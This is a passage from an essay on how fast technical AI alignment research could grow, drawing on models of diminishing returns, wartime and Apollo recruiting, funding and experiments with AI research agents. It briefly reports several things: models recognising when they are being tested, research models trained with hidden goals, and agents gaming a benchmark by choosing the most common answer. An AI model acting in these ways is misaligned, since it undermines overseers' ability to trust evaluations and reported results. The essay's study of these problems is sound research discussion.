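The random waits follow an exponential distribution, so with *n* approaches the average wait for the first success is 1/*n* of the average wait with one. It's implausible that trying a hundred approaches would solve alignment in four months, so there must be some minimum time. But even with a minimum of ten years, going from one approach to ten shortens the average wait by 18 years.

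Many approaches will never succeed, which is another reason to try more of them. If each has a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten will work is 40 percent. This holds only if they fail for unrelated reasons, because trying ten approaches that share a mistaken assumption is little better than trying one.

A reader who had followed several new academic fields argued that a difficult new field needs 30 to 40 years to mature, because young researchers at first elaborate the founders' ideas and serious criticism takes 20 to 30 years to develop. Alignment was then 10 to 15 years old. The reader could not think of anyone who had shortened this process, but was relying on an impression rather than a count of fields. Physicists went from splitting uranium to a working bomb in under seven years, although they could build on four decades of research into radioactivity.

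Critics also object to using the bomb project as a precedent. Governments and companies usually choose problems that look solvable. The United States committed itself to the bomb because it looked difficult but possible, while people who worry about advanced AI need a solution to alignment whether or not one is in sight. The objection is fair, because the bomb project's success shows what can be done with a problem that experts have already judged ready for a large workforce.

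### Diminishing returns

Economists often assume that the rate of progress varies as

*L*^*a*,

where *L* is the number of researchers and *a* is usually between 0 and 1. If *a* is 1, ten times the people make ten times the progress. If *a* is 0.75, they make 5.6 times the progress, and if *a* is 0.5, only 3.2 times.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why research differs from manufacturing. A company can double its output by building a second, identical factory, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because one copy of a discovery is enough. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different tasks at the same time and then combine the results.

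Some tasks also have to wait for others. Let *s* be the share of the work that people must do in sequence, and suppose that *n* times as many people do the rest *n* times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

If a fifth of the work has to be done in sequence, ten times as many people finish 3.6 times as fast. A hundred times as many finish 4.8 times as fast, and no number of people can finish more than five times as fast. Alignment researchers run into this limit when they need the result of one experiment to come up with the next.

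Trammell thinks the usual formula, *L*^*a*, is misleading for very large numbers of workers because it puts no ceiling on how much they can speed up progress. However many engineers join a robot factory, they cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, since they have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds. Better tools can raise the ceiling. For example, a simulator that let the engineers test many changes at once would allow more engineers to contribute.

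Fred Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim known as Brooks's law. Newcomers take time to become productive, and experienced staff have to stop work to teach them. Communication also becomes harder, because the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other rises from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred.

Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification." It applies to projects that are already late, and managers can avoid much of the trouble by adding people early and giving small teams separate parts of the work. For alignment, the law is mainly an argument against waiting. The program that van Merwijk imagined in 2022 would have started only when dangerous AI was a few months or years away, which is when newcomers would have been most disruptive.

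### How large is the exponent?

The most detailed evidence comes from software teams. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) studied 201 open-source projects with 2 to 1,711 developers and measured output in eight ways, such as the number of lines changed. Among projects with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling the team reduced output per person by 22 to 30 percent, which implies an *a* of about 0.5 to 0.6.

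Collaboration patterns change as a team grows, however, so the unadjusted comparison may better predict what happens when an organization hires. In that comparison, doubling the team reduced output per person by 13 to 21 percent, and *a* was about 0.7 to 0.8. Both comparisons measure output in lines of code, which is a poor measure of research progress. Team size alone also explained at most about a tenth of the variation in output per person.

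Other research has found that larger teams produce more per person. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which output grew faster than the team, though the advantage weakened above ten members. Gote and colleagues suspect that such results come from looking mostly at small teams, where people collaborate more as the team grows. Most technical AI safety groups are very small, so a few extra colleagues may well help them.

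Estimates for research itself are lower and less reliable. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined earlier estimates and found an average exponent of about 0.2. It also found signs of publication bias, and the exponent tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by the number of workers. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) explains that researchers use very different measures of effort and results, including money, staff and patents.

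An exponent of 0.2 is hard to believe for a single field. It would mean that a thousand researchers achieve only as much as one researcher working four times as fast. One participant in a debate about AI forecasts found even 0.4 implausible, because a thousand OpenAI researchers would then achieve only as much as one average colleague working 16 times as fast.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes the more optimistic value of 0.75 from earlier work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. This value is an assumption, not a measurement. The table shows what each value would mean for making ten times the progress in a field.

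| Basis for the exponent | *a* | Progress from ten times the people | Growth in staff needed for ten times the progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of published estimates for research | 0.2 | 1.6 times | 100,000 times |
| Software teams, adjusted for collaboration | 0.48–0.64 | 3.0–4.4 times | 37–121 times |
| Software teams, unadjusted | 0.66–0.80 | 4.6–6.3 times | 18–33 times |
| Common assumption in growth models | 0.75 | 5.6 times | 22 times |

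It is hard to tell from the growth of AI companies how much progress extra researchers produce, because the companies' computing power was growing quickly too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites estimates that the number of employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubled or tripled each year from 2022 to 2024, and that the efficiency of training methods improved about threefold a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that estimates from this period may credit researchers with gains that came from the extra computing. For the same reason, ten times as many alignment researchers would also need more computers.

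A value of *a* between 0.5 and 0.75 seems reasonable for research that people can divide among themselves. This range is a judgment based mostly on software, and it would be too high for work that depends on a few original ideas.

### Experiments that people can divide

Much of today's alignment research is experimental, which fits what employers told MATS about mostly wanting people who could run experiments quickly. Many of these experiments can be done at the same time. One group can evaluate a model for deception while another tests whether it resists being shut down. Many people can red-team the same model, deliberately attacking it in different ways to find its faults. Interpretability researchers can study different models or different parts of one model, and training experiments can run side by side.

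Researchers can also divide up the work of studying misbehavior that is still rare. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, they create "model organisms," AI models with a known flaw, much as biologists study fruit flies. One team might train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and twenty others could then try different ways of detecting it. Because the flaw is known, each team could check whether its method worked. Shared models could let more people work usefully at once, as a simulator would for Trammell's engineers.

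Experiments like these were central to a 2023 call for a far larger effort. Its author compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, and noted that OpenAI had only about seven people working on how to align systems more capable than humans. The author argued that excellent machine-learning researchers could now contribute, so funders should pay for programs on the scale of the Moon landing. Technical AI safety has since grown to at least 800 people, but its growth has been steady and far slower than Apollo's.

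Critics reply that most of the new people are working on the wrong part of the problem. *A central AI alignment problem* argues that almost nobody focuses on the most important technical challenges, such as how to direct a very capable system toward any chosen goal. *PSA*, a post by two people who work in AI safety, lists only a handful of groups and individuals working directly on aligning superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than people.

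One reply to that post put the number of people doing direct alignment work at a few hundred. That count included people who study how models generalize, how to supervise them and how to make them honest, on the grounds that many of the lessons will probably still apply to more powerful systems. Neither side can prove its case yet. Ten times as many experimenters would be very useful if the lessons carry over, but otherwise they would mostly learn more about systems that weren't dangerous.

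### Uranium plants and bomb designs

By 1942 physicists understood the basic science of a chain reaction, which grows if each atom that splits causes, on average, more than one other to split. They couldn't calculate this average from theory alone, partly because tiny impurities in the materials affected it, so they had to build experimental piles of uranium to measure it. One commenter on *PSA* treated these piles as proof that the project depended on trial and error, while another pointed out that the physicists knew what to measure and how to interpret it. Both are right, but the second point matters more for recruiting, because people can divide up the measurements once they agree on what the results mean.

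The Manhattan Project's largest remaining task was the industrial work of building and running the plants. Apollo was mainly an engineering project. Anyone could check whether it had met its goal, and each contractor had detailed specifications.

Alignment has no agreed test of success for systems more capable than people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, explains that if a person can read what a model did and see what was wrong, researchers can correct the fault and try again. They lose this feedback once a model's work is too complex for people to understand. A future model might, for example, design its successor in hundreds of thousands of lines of code and add a safety proof that no human could follow. Asking the model whether the design was safe would help only if people already knew it was honest.

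Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, carrying out the Apollo program, or solving P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Hubinger thinks that current models are fairly well aligned but that alignment could still quite possibly be as hard as Apollo, because researchers have not yet met the hardest parts. One reader of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disagreed, arguing that today's AI is already somewhat reassuring because its intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimization.

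However, a problem could be as hard as Apollo and still not divide into enough separate tasks to occupy most of Apollo's workers. An easy problem could also be dangerous if there is only one chance to solve it. The inventor of a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 reportedly left out the brakes and hit a wall. Later engineers could learn from that, but developers might not get a second attempt with an AI system that escaped their control.

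Alignment therefore includes tasks with very different wartime counterparts. The matches in this table are rough.

| Alignment work | How researchers can check the result | Nearest counterpart in the bomb project |
|---|---|---|
| Routine evaluations and red-teaming | See whether the model misbehaves | Running a uranium plant |
| Interpretability | Predict what a model will do from its internal workings, then test it | Measuring experimental piles |
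| Finding flaws that someone planted in a model | Compare the answer with the known flaw | Testing parts of the implosion bomb |
| Supervising work that is too complex for people to check | Practice on cases that experts can still judge | Designing the implosion bomb |
| Aligning a system more capable than people at the first attempt | No agreed method | Designing a bomb without a test explosion |

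Even routine evaluations differ from plant work at Oak Ridge. Engineers there could simplify an operator's job because they knew the correct meter reading, and a calutron worked the same way whether or not anyone was watching. Hubinger points to signs that AI models are getting better at recognizing when someone is testing them. A good result may show only that the model behaves well during evaluations, so somebody has to keep designing better tests.

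The bomb project also shows how a conceptual problem can become work that many people can share. A thousand machinists would have been little use to the small group that first explored implosion. Once Oppenheimer committed Los Alamos to the idea, whole divisions could work on it, and soldiers could cast and machine the explosives. If one approach to alignment becomes clearly better than the others, far more people could help than can today. Until then, the strongest reason to expand conceptual research is that the field could try more approaches.

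### Would rapid growth lower standards?

The formula for diminishing returns treats every researcher as equally good. One forecaster estimated that the number of employees working on language models at a leading AI company roughly tripled each year, but their combined ability only doubled because average quality fell. On those figures, each newcomer contributed about half as much as an existing employee.

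If the same happened in alignment, a tenfold increase in researchers would have the effect of a 5.5-fold increase. Progress would then increase by a factor of 2.3 to 3.6 instead of 3.2 to 5.6. The forecaster's figures are guesses, but a loss this large would change the result about as much as the choice between the two exponents does.

Average quality could fall without making anyone's work worse. The best researchers would still be there, and newcomers improve with experience. The fellowships reject so many applicants that they could probably grow a good deal before running out of strong ones. The greater danger is that weaker newcomers would take up the time of the field's few mentors.

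Poor work could also mislead outsiders. In 2023 the organizers of one fellowship worried that projects that made AI easier to sell without making it safer might win over funders and the public. They preferred to stay selective until the field was larger and its priorities more secure. Their concern is a reasonable argument for selecting people carefully but a weak one for keeping the field small, since a tiny field has few people to spot bad work.

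A fast influx could also speed up capabilities research. The organizers feared that some fellows would use their training to make AI more powerful and take places from people who cared more about its risks. One critic thought guarding against this was futile, because everyone already knew AI was the best field for money and status. The organizers agreed they were unlikely to add much to the excitement about AI. They also guessed one extra safety researcher was worth five to ten extra capabilities researchers, most of whom they thought did little of importance.

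If that guess were right, a program could send five of every six graduates into capabilities research and still break even. The guess has some logic behind it, because with the same exponent in both fields, an extra person adds a larger percentage to the progress of the smaller one. Technical AI safety probably has between 800 and 3,000 people, and four of the frontier labs together had more than 11,000 employees, so by this measure a newcomer would matter roughly 4 to 14 times as much in safety as in capabilities. But a graduate who has worked with mentors from a frontier lab may be much more useful to capabilities research than the average person in it.

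People who stay in alignment may also contribute to capabilities. According to *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, most research that helps people direct AI systems probably also makes the systems more capable. For instance, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers makes them better behaved and more useful as products. The overlap is probably smaller in work such as detecting planted flaws. A larger field would therefore do less to speed up capabilities if most of its growth were in testing and detection, which are also among the easiest kinds of alignment research to divide among more people.

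## Could the recruiting methods of the 1940s and 1960s work for alignment?

Most of these methods could work for alignment in a milder form, and governments and funders are already trying several of them. Compulsion is the least likely to work.

| Method then | Nearest equivalent now | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Draft deferments and forced releases | None for researchers | No legal power, and unwilling researchers would be little use |
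| Borrowed electricians and military officers | Secondments | Conflicts of interest |
| Companies reassigning their own engineers | Labs moving staff from capabilities to safety | Competition between labs |
| Research contracts with universities | The UK's Alignment Project | Modest grants and no regular schedule |
| Senior scientists recruiting in person | Funders approaching researchers directly | Few people to do it |
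| Higher pay | Salaries near lab level at some nonprofits | No shares in the company, and few qualified candidates |
| Government posts outside normal pay rules | The UK AI Security Institute | Lower pay than nonprofits offer, and slow security clearance |

### Compulsion and priority

The wartime government had limited power over civilian scientists. Draft deferments mostly kept young technical men out of the armed forces, and even when the government forced an employer to release a worker, the worker could refuse the new job.

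These powers would achieve little now. The United States has not drafted anyone since 1973, so it has no deferments to offer. AI researchers don't need a government certificate to change jobs, and California, where several frontier labs are headquartered, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. A government that wanted to go further would have to order researchers into particular jobs, which even General Groves could not do with civilians. It would also be hard to tell whether a reluctant researcher was trying, since a supervisor often can't say how long a good idea should take.

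Governments do use compulsion on AI companies, but to control their models. In June 2026 President Trump gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to restrict two of its models to US citizens, according to a member of the House of Lords in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Regulation could create safety jobs without directing anyone into them. One bill under discussion in Washington would require large AI developers to undergo outside safety audits. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models, might carry out such audits. Its president, Chris Painter, told the news site Business Insider that clear rules might bring more AI company employees to METR and that the field could then grow very quickly, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the site's report. METR would gain from such a law, but Painter's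 expectation fits what happened with Apollo, when aerospace companies hired tens of thousands of engineers because NASA had ordered rockets from them.

Borrowing staff, as the Manhattan Project did with electricians and NASA did with military officers, is another mild substitute for compulsion. The UK AI Security Institute already allows secondments, according to a copy of one of its job advertisements on Jobs Radar. A lab might be more willing to lend engineers than to lose them, but an engineer on loan could hardly judge that lab's models independently.

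### Moving teams inside the labs

Frontier labs could expand safety research faster than anyone else by reassigning their own employees, as DuPont did for Hanford. They already know the models, have access to the computers, and could move with their managers. By Olson's rough estimate, four labs had about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. Moving one in twenty of the others would add about 530 people and more than double the safety staff. The labs would have to draw them from a smaller group, however, because many of the other employees sell products or run offices.

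The obstacle is competition between AI companies. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that every frontier company underinvests in safety because falling behind would do it too much harm. This is the opinion of one researcher who had just resigned to join METR, but the incentive is real. A lab that moved a tenth of its capabilities researchers to safety would bear the whole burden, while its rivals would benefit from any results it published. An agreement between the labs or a legal minimum would spread the burden.

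Some employees might welcome the change. 金融界 reports that more than 1,300 people at frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 warning that AI might be developing faster than people can control it. If one in ten of them changed jobs, safety research would gain about 130 people who already know how the most advanced models work. But signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and some signatories presumably work on safety already.

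### Contracts with universities

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the closest current equivalent to the wartime research contracts. It pays researchers to work on alignment without leaving their own institutions. In February 2026 its funding reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and it made its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

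The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for grants from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, and roughly one in thirteen of the original applicants received a grant. The recipients work in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

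Two of the leading recipients, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are economists who study how rules and incentives shape behavior. They plan to apply this work to controlling AI systems and to study what happens when designers choose what a system remembers or forgets. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the method will produce.

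Grants like these ease the shortage of supervisors, because professors already supervise students and can judge work in their own disciplines. The professors may still need help seeing which problems matter for alignment. The institute offers each project an expert in the subject to discuss ideas with.

These grants are small compared with the wartime contracts, which supported whole laboratories. They ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, £27 million pays for 135 people for two years. At that rate, redirecting a university group of 20 people would cost £2 million a year, twice the largest grant.

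The project also lacks continuity. In February the institute and the government both promised a second round in the summer of 2026. By August the institute said it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Professors have to plan several years ahead when they take on a doctoral student, so uncertainty about the next round discourages the long commitments a growing field needs. Payment is also difficult for small groups because the money normally arrives monthly in arrears, after recipients report on their milestones, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

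### Asking people in person

*Industrializing a small field* calls waiting for applications "pull." It recommends more "push," in which funders decide what research they need, find people doing something similar and ask what it would take for them to switch.

The essay's wartime example is a British report that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium, far less than earlier estimates. The head of the American uranium committee locked the report in his safe without showing it to his colleagues. The physicist Mark Oliphant then flew to the United States and visited scientists until they took the report seriously.

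The essay's modern example concerns Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, cryptographers whose 2010 paper described "covert adversaries," who are willing to cheat but want to avoid being caught. Researchers now use the idea to design ways to verify what AI developers are doing. The essay reports no public sign that a safety funder had offered the two cryptographers money to continue. The Alignment Project funds several cryptographers, but by the essay's count only one grant is explicitly for verification.

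This is weak evidence of a general failure, because a funder could have approached them privately. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, usually finds its grants through its own research rather than applications. An open call also attracted Bergemann, Morris and Silverstein, who were already senior in other fields.

The essay is more persuasive about whom to recruit. Bush's circle recruited leaders who could bring colleagues and laboratories with them, while most safety programs select one person at a time. Even programs for independent researchers are small. MATS now offers residencies of 6 to 24 months at $155,000 to $285,000 a year, according to cleverhack, but accepts at most 30 applicants annually.

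Personal recruitment also depends on who asks. Bush had the president's authority, and the war gave scientists a reason to leave their other work. The Alignment Project has some of the necessary standing, since its advisers include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. A phone call from one of them would probably do more to persuade a professor than an advertisement would.

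### Paying more

Money alone has not let METR grow as much as it wants. In March 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff* listing offered research jobs at $285,548 to $503,116 a year. That summer, METR had 35 employees. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told Business Insider that it could raise enough money to become many times larger, but that its growth was limited by the supply of people.

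Barnes probably meant people who meet METR's standards. The advertisement asks for someone who can lead large projects from idea to finished product, and METR (2026) required at least eight years' experience for a cloud engineering post. Other employers in the field also say they mainly lack people who need little supervision. Higher salaries can attract such people from other jobs, but they don't quickly increase the total number.

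METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top labs. The labs also give employees shares, which METR can't do because it is a nonprofit. At a company whose value is rising quickly, the shares can be worth more than the salary.

It is unclear how many of METR's employees are new to safety research. Someone involved in its hiring said that only two or three had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. A critic recognized about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around the field for four to eight years. Both could be right, since people can spend years around a field without working in it full-time. The distinction matters because hiring someone who already works in safety, as METR did when Benton moved there from Anthropic, doesn't make the field larger.

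As a nonprofit, METR can also sponsor American work visas without entering the annual lottery that limits most companies. This lets it hire from abroad, as NASA did with the Avro engineers from Canada, but without waiting for a foreign employer to cancel a project.

### The new donations

Safety funders will soon have far more money. According to one tally from the summer of 2026, they donated about $550 million in 2025 and were expected to donate about $1.8 billion in 2026. These figures are partly guesses, count some money twice, and include funding for work other than alignment research.

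Anthropic's shareholders could give much more. Its seven founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, and early in 2026 each held just over 1.8 percent of the company, so together the pledges covered about a tenth of Anthropic. The company went public in November, and the Associated Press reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading. A tenth of that is $175 billion, although the founders' percentages have presumably shrunk as the company issued new shares. The pledges are not legally binding, the share price could fall, and the founders may spend much of the money on other causes.

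Someone then has to decide where the money goes. At Coefficient Giving, three people investigated more than $140 million of technical safety grants in 2025, up from $40 million the year before, when the team was a third of the size. A staff member thought the grants had remained about as effective per dollar. If so, a shortage of grantmakers had been limiting spending, and hiring more of them is a fairly quick way to spend more without lowering standards. The team might eventually run out of strong projects to fund.

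Some organizations won't take the money. METR accepts free computing from frontier labs but, to stay independent, takes no funding from them or their employees. Other critics worry that Anthropic's donors will favor technical research over campaigns to restrict AI companies. That preference would help alignment research grow, but it could also make the field depend on the success of a company whose models it is supposed to scrutinize.

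A sudden loss of funding is a more familiar danger. The Future Fund, which drew its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed in 2022 after making grants for less than a year. One observer recalled that many people had left their jobs to start safety organizations and then faced much tougher competition for the remaining money. Physicists had a similar experience when government spending fell around 1970.

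### A government that hired quickly

The British government has built one of the largest technical safety teams in the world at the UK AI Security Institute, which it founded as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. By May 2024, a parliamentary committee was praising the institute's "impressive and growing" team, according to Research Professional News. In 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. If it started with almost none, it added about three a month on average.

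UK AISI recruited experienced leaders. It says chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and research director Chris Summerfield had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and the interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. These leaders could judge other candidates and probably made the institute more attractive to them.

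The institute also avoids some of the usual limits on government pay, much as NASA did with its exempt posts. Most offers for one technical job ranged from £65,000 to £145,000, including a special technical allowance, and the employer adds a pension contribution of almost 29 percent of base salary. The top of that range is about $196,000 at $1.35 to the pound, well below METR's lowest research salary. The best candidates can often choose between London and Berkeley, although the two are different labor markets.

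Government employment has other drawbacks. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* mentions frustration with rigid promotion structures and slow security clearance. Experts who have not lived in Britain for long may be unable to share what they know in classified settings, which makes it harder to recruit internationally.

In October 2026 the institute's job board listed only eight openings, and at least four were general invitations to express interest. Such a short list does not suggest rapid expansion, though it doesn't prove that the institute is struggling to find people. That could change, because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute the same month. If each employee costs £150,000 a year, the money could pay for 200 more people for four years, provided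 none of it went on computing or tests.

### Adding 5,000 people in three years

Suppose that funders and governments used all the voluntary methods at once to try to add 5,000 people to technical AI safety in three years. The field would have to grow from about 1,100 full-time staff to 6,100, or by 77 percent a year, which is faster than the 60 percent that NASA's contractors averaged between 1960 and 1965. The calculation depends on the following assumptions.

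| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Departures | 12% of staff each year | NASA's turnover in 1962 |
| Hires who need no close supervision | One in three | Guess |
| Supervision for the others | One year | Guess |
| Newcomers per supervisor | Four | Guess, with research managers helping |
| Supervisors at the start | 220 | Guess, a fifth of current staff |
| Average salary | $270,000 | Roughly midway between typical offers at METR and the UK institute |
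| Benefits, offices and administration | 30% of salary | Guess |
| Computing | $104,000 per person a year | MATS's allowance of $2,000 a week |

Replacing people who leave raises the number of hires to about 5,800. More than half of them would have to start in the third year. The last two columns of the table below show how many supervisors would be available at the start of each year if their number grew by 21 percent a year, as the field does now, or by 47 percent a year, as it would if each supervisor trained one successor a year and the training took three years.

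| Year | Staff at year's end | Hires | Supervisors needed | Available at 21% growth | Available at 47% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,950 | 980 | 163 | 220 | 220 |
| 2 | 3,450 | 1,730 | 289 | 266 | 323 |
| 3 | 6,100 | 3,070 | 511 | 322 | 475 |

At today's growth rate, the field would be about 190 supervisors short in the third year. Recruiters could approach that many suitable professors and research managers individually. But if every hire needed close supervision, the field would need 767 supervisors that year and be more than 400 short.

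The plan also needs about 1,900 hires who can work without close supervision. That is 7.5 percent of the authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, but 22 percent of those who probably work in the United States. At their peak, NASA's programs employed about 15 percent of the country's research scientists and engineers, so an American program would have to recruit abroad or hire a larger share of its domestic pool than NASA did.

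The other 3,900 hires would equal less than 1 percent of American AI development workers. If technical fellowship programs stayed at their 2026 size, the hires would equal between half and two-thirds of the people completing them, though some of those people would not be new recruits.

The 5,000 additional people would cost about $2.3 billion a year once they were all at work. If hiring were spread evenly through each year, the first three years would cost about $2.6 billion in total. The annual cost is more than the main funders expected to spend on all AI safety work in 2026, but a little over 1 percent of what the Anthropic founders' pledges might be worth. At Coefficient Giving's 2025 pace, distributing $2.3 billion a year would take about 50 grant investigators. Competition for staff would raise pay, and each 10 percent increase for the new people would add about $175 million a year.

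The plan would be much easier to carry out over five years instead of three. The field would then grow by 41 percent a year, slightly slower than the scientific workforce of NASA and its contractors grew. In the busiest year it would need about 380 supervisors and have about 470, even if their number grew by only 21 percent a year. This result depends heavily on the guess that 220 people can supervise newcomers now. If only 110 can, the field would have too few supervisors from the second year and would be about 145 short by the fifth.

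## Can AI agents make up for a shortage of researchers?

AI agents could do some of the work of those 5,000 people. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, such as by writing code, running it and fixing the errors. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers can handle. Groves and Webb had no equivalent, since every physicist took years to train and every calutron operator needed recruiting and housing. So far, agents have done best on alignment problems where a computer can score the answer. They have done badly on research that a person has to judge, and people who can judge it are what the field lacks most.

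### What the companies plan

In its September 2026 report *Research acceleration*, OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that it could work on alignment too. The company says it already has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

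Anthropic's reason for automating alignment research, given in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), is to let safety work keep pace as AI begins to build itself. The company has also published two direct tests of whether agents can do this research.

### Two experiments at Anthropic

In the first experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This imitates a problem people may face when they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The score for each method was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

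(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*).

Here *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak one, and *C* is the strong model's accuracy after training on the correct answers. If these were 60, 75 and 80 percent, the score would be 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 within five days. The copies worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

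The comparison favors the agents, because 800 hours is about five months of one person's work and the researchers were only tuning known methods. But five months of a researcher's time would cost several times $18,000, and one person couldn't do that much work in five days.

The methods did not always work in other settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance, though they suspected that they had set up the test poorly. The agents also found shortcuts. For example, the most common answer to a problem in the mathematics data was often correct, so an agent could score well by choosing it, without solving the supervision problem.

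In the second experiment, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Monitoring software rejected methods that broke the rules, and a separate test disqualified those that made the model less capable. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

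Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for two and a half years on average. These ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents found better ones on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computers that trained the small models, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

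Chen and colleagues point out that this comparison was also unequal. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates quality. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random error, the top score would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations too high. A later version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), adds that researchers at frontier labs might have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources.

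Running more copies of a model may also add less variety than hiring more people. When Wen and colleagues let the agents choose their own directions, most soon settled on a few similar ideas. Assigning each agent a different direction produced faster progress and a higher final score, but in the second experiment variety made no clear difference. A lack of variety would matter most in conceptual research, where the best reason to add people is to try approaches that don't share the same mistakes.

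### Research without a ready-made score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agents wrote as they would a conference submission.

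Both authors rejected the results, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Within ten hours, both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims. AI reviewers warned them about many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

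The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. But in a repeat of one test, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the failures were probably not due only to Claude or its setup.

Another test suggests that agents need more than a clear score to improve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Each had a benchmark to improve and 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

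The standard was higher in Epoch's test than in Anthropic's experiments, because the agents had to match a recent discovery that already improved on strong methods. Two newer models had probably seen the paper during training but still did not fully solve the task, so carrying out a known idea can be difficult too. However, Epoch has tested only one discovery so far, and the agents might do better on another.

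Agents also seem poor at choosing research questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents picked their own topics and wrote five complete papers. AI reviewers rated the papers good enough or borderline for a workshop, but not good enough for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody compared these ratings with human reviewers' decisions.

These weaknesses may not last. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff sampled ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' research judgment.

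### When delegating saves time

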